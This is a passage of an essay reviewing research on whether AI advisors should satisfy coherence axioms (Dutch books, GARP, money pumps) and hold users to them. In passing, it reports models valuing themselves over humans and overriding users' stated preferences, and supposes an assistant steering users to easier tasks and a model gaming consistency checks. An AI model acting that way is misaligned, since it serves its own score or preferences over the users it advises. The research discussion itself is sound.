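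When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by users' stated preferences instead, they found less anger and hostility, but possibly more content that agreed with users' existing views. Stated preferences are a better guide than clicks to what people want on reflection, but they are still opinions about a tweet, and someone may sincerely want posts that leave her less well informed.

A developer who simulates users still has to choose which result to score. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a recommender on a simulator's predictions, much as hindsight simulation does, but its simulator predicts how users will engage with each item. If engagement and welfare diverge, a more accurate simulator will only make the recommender better at increasing engagement, which is the wrong goal.

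### Asking people later

Developers can avoid simulation by asking users again after they act on the advice. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated on long-term well-being. They point out that people in a trial of AI advice followed it readily but were no better off. They propose follow-up questions days or weeks later about regret and progress toward goals, along with standard scales such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. In one example, a user keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything, and the assistant keeps answering that the person is probably just busy. Each answer is reasonable and comforting, but over several weeks the answers can keep the user from facing the truth.

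Regret and progress toward a user's own goals are better measures than general life satisfaction for judging advice by the user's standards. Someone who leaves a good job to care for a dying parent may be less happy a year later and still be sure she chose well. An assistant trained on happiness alone would learn to advise people like her to keep the job.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that follow-ups are noisy and can intrude on privacy, and that a company may impose its own idea of well-being. They answer that users should opt in, know what the mode is for, and be able to override it. This reasonably addresses the worry about paternalism, but opting in makes the data less representative, since people who choose a mode that challenges them probably respond better to challenges than others do.

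Some recent studies that seem to measure the later benefits of advice only measure what raters expect those benefits to be. Kumar and colleagues trained a model to vary its approach to people's problems instead of always reassuring them, and asked 159 people with experience of giving advice to judge the replies. The raters thought the new model's advice would help more in the long term than the original model's, but they also saw more potential for harm. None of them had the problems themselves, and nobody followed the advice, so the study did not measure its effects. Asking raters to think about the long term may still improve their forecasts.

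In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated their conversations with language models over two weeks and rated them again an average of about 44 hours later. Some changed their ratings after running the code, cooking the recipe or trying the idea that a model had suggested. The study is too small to show how often ratings change, and 44 hours is too soon to judge advice about a career.

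Participants also gave follow-up ratings for only 71 of the 182 conversations, which would be a serious problem for a company that trained on such data. Suppose an assistant helps 50 people and harms 50. If 60% of those it helped answer the follow-up but only 20% of those it harmed do, 30 of the 40 replies will be favorable, and the assistant will seem to help 75% of its users. The company could pay a random sample of users to answer and keep contacting those who don't reply. It would also need a comparison group, as any test of advice does, which it could create by giving randomly chosen users different versions of the assistant.

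## Whether AI systems held to coherence should hold users to it

Asking people how advice turned out takes weeks, and many never reply. Developers can test an AI model's consistency much faster, because they need only the model's answers. Andrews proposes using such tests to evaluate and train models. Developers who do this must decide whether their models should hold users to the axioms these tests check. Most of the reasons for holding a model to those axioms do not apply to people.

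### Penalizing incoherent probabilities

Suppose a model gives a 0.6 probability of rain tomorrow and a 0.5 probability of no rain. By its own figures, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 60 cents, and one that pays $1 if it doesn't is worth 50 cents. A bettor sells the model half a ticket of each kind for 30 + 25 = 55 cents. Whatever the weather, the bettor pays out 50 cents and keeps 5.

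These two bets form a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can construct one against a set of probabilities if and only if the probabilities are incoherent. Andrews turns the theorem into a penalty, which is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked:

$$L(p)=\max_{b}\ \min_{\omega}\ \sum_i b_i\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}_i(\omega)-p_i\bigr),\qquad \sum_i |b_i|\le 1.$$

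Here *p* is the model's probability for event *i*, and *b* is the bettor's stake on it, which is negative when the bettor sells. The term **1** equals 1 if the event happens in state ω and 0 if it doesn't. With a stake of −0.5 on each event, the bettor's profit is

$$\text{rain: } -0.5(0.4)-0.5(-0.5)=0.05,\qquad \text{no rain: } -0.5(-0.6)-0.5(0.5)=0.05.$$

No other stakes guarantee more, so the penalty is 0.05. For an event and its opposite, the penalty is half the difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities. The man who was 99% sure that HIV doesn't cause AIDS would therefore get a penalty of zero, while the believer whose probabilities added up to 100.9% would get 0.0045. Andrews acknowledges that coherence is not enough for good behavior, and he wants developers to use the penalties alongside other training signals.

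For purchases, Andrews uses 1 minus the CCEI as the penalty. The CCEI can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP, as it did for the shopper who bought 4 ounces of each drink. Andrews proves that this almost never happens if the tester draws the prices at random and the model spends its whole budget each time and bases each choice only on the current prices and income.

Andrews bases another penalty on Echenique and Saito's test of beliefs and risk aversion, which the gambler with the rain and dry tickets fails. The tester shrinks the larger holding in each comparison until the contradiction disappears. The gambler held 2.5 times as many expensive tickets as cheap ones each day, so the larger holding must shrink to 0.4 of its size, and the penalty is 0.6.

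Andrews suggests giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because answers given in different roles needn't agree. He also suggests describing the same problem in several ways and counting any contradictions. When Ruth chose a different fund after her advisor reworded the description, the advisor had reason to ask her about it. If a model's answer changes with the wording, Andrews would train the inconsistency away.

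### How consistent models are

In an early study from 2023, Chen and co-authors asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in four areas, including food and risky investments. Andrews reports that its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four, compared with 0.881 for the Dutch adults described earlier. But each problem had only two goods, and there were relatively few budgets, so the model had few opportunities to make inconsistent choices. Andrews also cites a 2025 study in which giving models a specialist role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made them substantially less consistent.

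Later findings differ on whether larger models are more consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot. Fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle among the largest models, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce, and smaller models produced more cycles. They also found cases in which models valued themselves over humans, so more consistent preferences were not necessarily better.

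Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that this test was too easy. They took 100 of the same statements and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A series might run from saving one endangered species to saving seven. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers saving three species to some other outcome, it should also prefer saving four. A series passed against a given statement if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

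On average, 59.5% of the series passed. When models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so they could tell which was better. Letting a model reason before answering usually helped:

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
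| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The full GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini, which counts against the claim that consistency grows with size.

However, the test is so strict that one changed answer out of 140 can make a series fail. If a model always preferred the series to the other statement but gave the wrong answer at random once in 100 trials, only about 31% of its series would pass. Ajayi and colleagues used the setting that makes models' answers least random, so such slips were probably rarer. Random slips at a constant rate also wouldn't explain why, with reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time on statements about life and species but only 39% on personal freedom. But slips may be more common when two options are close, and on a softer measure, the win rates mostly rose as they should. The results show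 inconsistency, but the 59.5% figure probably overstates it.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their average return and risk. None of the models chose an investment with a lower return and more risk. Eleven scored at least 0.957 out of 1 for transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. The models did much worse, scoring from 0.122 to 0.920, when the researchers added a third investment that was plainly inferior to one of the others. This should not have changed the odds of choosing one original investment over the other, but it did. Many models also favored an option because of its position in the list, even when the options were identical. These effects rarely changed which investment a model preferred unless the two were close.

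The models in that study had to answer immediately. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that models which reason before answering follow the axioms of expected utility more closely than those that don't. Coherence seems harder to achieve in moral choices. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models each answered 12 sets of questions, and a single ranking of moral principles could explain the answers in 36 of the 60 sets. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 out of 12.

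A model's choices can also conflict with its stated beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), by Yamin and colleagues, found that the probabilities models stated in medical diagnosis tasks often did not fully account for their decisions, although the discrepancies were small in the strongest models. By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models accepted or declined work roughly as they should, given their own stated chances of success. A model that overestimated its chances could still pass that test. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that rewording the instructions changed how likely something had to be before weaker models acted on it.

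These studies used different models and tests, so their results don't combine into one overall score. Models do well when they choose between a few clearly described options, and less well when the wording, order or number of options changes. A company deploying an AI advisor should therefore test it with the sets of options its users will see.

### Consistent forecasters and accurate ones

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues measure a model's inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against its forecasts. Their measure assumes an automated market in which prices move as the trader buys. In such a market, a trader could guarantee a profit of about 0.0102 from the rain forecasts, just over the 0.01 at which a forecast fails their test.

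Andrews reports that Paleka and colleagues found that consistency predicted AI forecasters' accuracy. In the study of men's beliefs about prostate cancer, however, the correlation was practically zero. One possible reason is that AI forecasters differ greatly in general ability, and a better model is likely to be both more consistent and better informed. The men were mostly economists, whose abilities may have varied less. If this explanation is right, consistency is a useful sign of a good AI forecaster but doesn't make the forecaster accurate.

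Andrews also describes a 2025 study by Chandak and co-authors, who trained a model on how real events turned out. Its forecasts became more consistent even though the training did not target consistency. This makes sense because the true probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, so forecasts that get closer to both have less room to contradict each other. But training only for consistency need not improve accuracy, because a model could give every event and its opposite a 50% chance and never contradict itself on such pairs.

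Developers should train forecasters on outcomes where they can, and use consistency checks for questions whose answers are years away. They should also keep some checks out of training, because a model trained to pass all of them may learn to do so without forecasting any better, and its scores would then no longer indicate which forecasts to trust.

### Consistent advice that doesn't suit the user

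*Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) examines what a user can learn from an AI advisor's recommendations. In their model, the advisor first interprets the list of options, perhaps wrongly, and then recommends whichever option it ranks highest. Users see only the recommendations, not the interpretation or the ranking.

In one of their examples, a user ranks three options *x*, *y* and *z* in that order. The advisor's recommendations are consistent, but they show only that it ranks *x* above *y*. It might rank *z* first, second or last. If an advisor never recommends *z*, it may dislike *z* or fail to notice it. Its recommendations so far may all suit the user, but if an update helps it notice *z*, it may start recommending *z*, the user's least favorite option, even though its ranking hasn't changed.

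A consistent advisor can even recommend something that isn't on the list. Suppose an advisor ranks cash above bonds and bonds above stocks, but reads "cash" as bonds, "bonds" as stocks, and "stocks" as cash. When a user asks it to choose between bonds and stocks, it reads the options as stocks and cash, and recommends cash, which wasn't offered. Kops and Tsakas prove that such an advisor still passes a demanding set of consistency tests. To rule this out, they require its choices to come from the actual list and to satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, which the dinner guest broke.

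An advisor that reads every list correctly can still consistently pursue the wrong goal. If it always recommends the cheapest insurance plan, it will pass any test of consistency, even when a customer would happily pay more to keep her pharmacist. To find out whether its recommendations suit her, a developer has to compare them with what she wants.

### Which reasons apply to people

One reason to hold a model to the axioms is that incoherence can make it exploitable. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chadwick and co-authors, who showed that traders can exploit incoherent language models through Dutch books and money pumps. A model that handles purchases could lose its user's money this way. If it doesn't remember past conversations, it won't notice that the same trader has already exploited it, and if a million copies each lose a cent on a trade, their users lose $10,000 in total. People are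 much less vulnerable because they usually learn after a few losing rounds. Researchers have found hardly any evidence of people being exploited by money pumps outside the laboratory.

Testing a model also takes much less time than testing a person. Ajayi and colleagues asked a single model about 420,000 questions, which would take a person about 29 working weeks to answer at ten seconds each. Any practical test of a person has to use far fewer, and tired people give careless answers, so a violation is weaker evidence about a person than about a model. A developer can also repeat a question to a model without the earlier answer affecting the new one, which makes it easier to tell a slip from a lasting inconsistency.

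Copies of a model advise many different people, who can reasonably expect equal treatment. If two customers have the same needs but get different plans because the website listed the plans in a different order, one of them may have grounds to complain. Training the model can fix the problem for everyone at once. Ruth owes nobody the same kind of consistency when she chooses a fund for herself, because no other customer gets a worse fund if she changes her mind between March and April.

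When a model takes an axiom test, the tester writes everything the model knows about the situation, so no unrecorded fact can explain a contradiction in its choices. People's choices often depend on facts the tester doesn't know, such as a rent payment or a dinner party. This difference will shrink as AI agents keep memories and work on long tasks, because an agent may then have a good reason for changing its choice that the tester doesn't know about. Testers should check an agent's records before calling its choices inconsistent, as they should ask a person for reasons.

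Ajayi and colleagues add that people can't trust an AI system whose choices in one situation don't help predict its choices in another. This reason is strong for an agent that acts on a user's behalf, since the user won't be there to check each decision. It also applies to people who act for others, such as judges and doctors, but hardly at all to someone choosing her own lunch.

### Whether rationality requires coherence

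Even if developers had equally good evidence about people and models, they would still need a reason to think that breaking an axiom is irrational. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments are meant to provide one. They begin with completeness, the requirement that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

Suppose Ruth can't decide between a job in Paris and a job in Boston. The Paris employer adds $1,000 to its offer, and she still can't decide. She isn't indifferent, because then the extra $1,000 would have made her choose Paris. If her preferences have a gap like this, she could swap the improved Paris offer for the Boston one, and then swap Boston for the original Paris offer. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they cost her $1,000.

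In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deny that rationality requires completeness. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who pointed out that a person can avoid this loss by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down. Ruth would refuse Paris without the extra $1,000 if she had already given up Paris with it. She can take Boston or keep the better Paris offer without ever ranking the two cities. Petersen formalized this idea as a rule and showed that it protects people with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

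Gustafsson can reply that rational choice depends only on the options still ahead, as he assumes. If that is right, Ruth's choice between Boston and the original Paris offer should not depend on a better offer she no longer has. The assumption is attractive because people often make mistakes by dwelling on the past, such as sitting through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. But here, remembering a rejected offer saves Ruth $1,000 and has no downside. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that this gives us reason to doubt Gustafsson's assumption. It also casts doubt on his arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence, because they rely on completeness.

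Thornley asks whether advanced AI systems will follow the axioms and takes no position on whether rationality requires them. His rule also depends on memory. Ruth remembers the offer she turned down, but a model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of earlier offers unless its developer provides one. A gap in preferences is therefore more dangerous for a model without that record than for Ruth.

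Some contradictions remain unacceptable even if we reject completeness, the requirement that a person rank every pair of options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many decision theorists require only that it be possible to fill the gaps in a person's preferences without creating a contradiction. Ruth, who hasn't ranked the two cities, passes this test because she could later rank either one first. Someone who prefers car B to A, C to B, and A to C fails it, because adding preferences can't remove the cycle. An advisor that adopts this standard can therefore point out a cycle, but it shouldn't treat "I can't decide" as a mistake.

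Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that the axioms demand too much, because for many utility functions, finding the best choice takes more computation than any realistic person or machine can do. Following simpler rules may be more sensible. They add that almost any behavior, including doing nothing, maximizes some utility function, so knowing that an AI system is coherent reveals little about what it will do.

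Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would not hold even AI systems to coherence across everything they do. If an assistant tries to maximize its total score across all tasks, and it scores 0.9 on easy requests and 0.5 on hard ones, it has a reason to persuade users to ask for easier things. The researchers suggest building systems that have consistent preferences within each task but no preference about which task users give them. Andrews's advice to test one role at a time is compatible with this. For example, a developer can require a travel assistant to rank flights consistently without requiring it to rank flights against medical treatments.

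### How a model's standard reaches its users

A model can in effect hold users to coherence by acting on its own preferences instead of theirs, even if its developer never decided that it should. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites another study by Yamin and colleagues, which found that models tend to revert to their own preferences instead of faithfully adopting the ones the user specified. Stating a preference clearly may therefore not be enough to make an agent follow it.

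Users also leave many preferences unstated, and the model then relies on its defaults. Tak and colleagues found that models which reason before answering tend to maximize average winnings unless told otherwise. Offered $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, such a model takes the gamble because it is worth $10 on average. A user who takes the $5 because she dislikes risk breaks no axiom, but an advisor with this default might call her choice a mistake. Tak and colleagues tested the models' own choices, so a developer would have to check whether the default also affects their advice.

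Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models without reasoning and found that all were averse to risk, but to very different degrees. Two people who give the same vague instruction to different models could therefore end up with different investments. Buchanan and Foster also trained one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to have a chosen level of risk aversion. They aimed for 0.0045 on their scale and measured 0.00456 afterward. This training is useful for making an agent act as its user would, but only if someone has first measured the user's attitude to risk. If the developer picks one level for everybody, the model will be consistent, but many users will get investments that don't suit them.

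Developers can also introduce a coherence standard through the methods they use to learn about people. Reward models do this by giving each answer a single score. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, built the standard into a system that predicts purchases. They generated 50,000 simulated shoppers who all satisfied GARP and used most of them to train a forecasting model made by Amazon. They tested it on 154 real people who had each divided a budget among three assets 50 times. The model had to predict up to 15 later choices from each person's first 35.

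Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP, but training the model on simulated consistent shoppers still reduced its average error by 31% when it predicted one choice ahead, and by 17% to 18% when it predicted five to fifteen. Assuming that people are consistent can therefore improve predictions even when most of them aren't. Some of the gain may have come from learning how budgets and prices work rather than from the shoppers' consistency. To separate the two, researchers could train another copy of the model on simulated shoppers who stay within their budgets but choose inconsistently.

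The gains were also uneven. When the model predicted ten choices ahead, the training improved predictions for 121 people and made them worse for 33. Predictions also tended to be better for people with a higher CCEI. A shop that used the model to order stock could accept uneven gains, because it needs good predictions on average. An assistant that ordered goods for each person would serve some of those 33 people worse after the training. Its developer could test the model with and without the training on each user's past choices, and use whichever version predicts that user's choices better.

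The same comparison could show whether a language model overestimates how consistent its users are. The developer would ask the model to predict choices that users have already made, then compare the number of contradictions in the predictions with the number in the real choices. If the predictions contain far fewer, the model may be mistaking ordinary inconsistency for a sign that something is wrong.

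### If people trade with machines

People have rarely been exploited as money pumps so far, but automated traders could change that. Few human traders would spend half an hour finding a cycle in someone's preferences and arranging the swaps just to take $2 from them. A program that could do it for a cent would profit from very small inconsistencies and could look for them in millions of people.

A program could spread the same trades over several months and hide them among ordinary purchases, so people might learn more slowly than they did in the arbitrage experiments. Those experiments don't measure this danger because people traded with an experimenter, and neither does the work by Chadwick and co-authors, who exploited models rather than people.

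Competition might limit the losses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Laibson and Yariv (2007) on how competitive markets protect people who don't follow expected utility. If one trader charges $2 for the last swap in a cycle, a rival can charge $1 and still make money, and further rivals can push the price toward zero. This protection is weaker if one company controls the market and only that company has a record of the person's past choices. To measure the losses, regulators could use test accounts that choose in cycles and compare what those accounts pay with what consistent ones pay.

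If automated traders started exploiting people, consistency would become more valuable, but people wouldn't need to become consistent to protect themselves. An assistant could keep a record of what its user has turned down and apply Thornley's rule for her. Suppose she has swapped car A for B and B for C, and a trader offers her A for C plus $200. The assistant can point out that she started with A and would be paying $200 to get it back. She can then refuse the trade without deciding which car she likes best.
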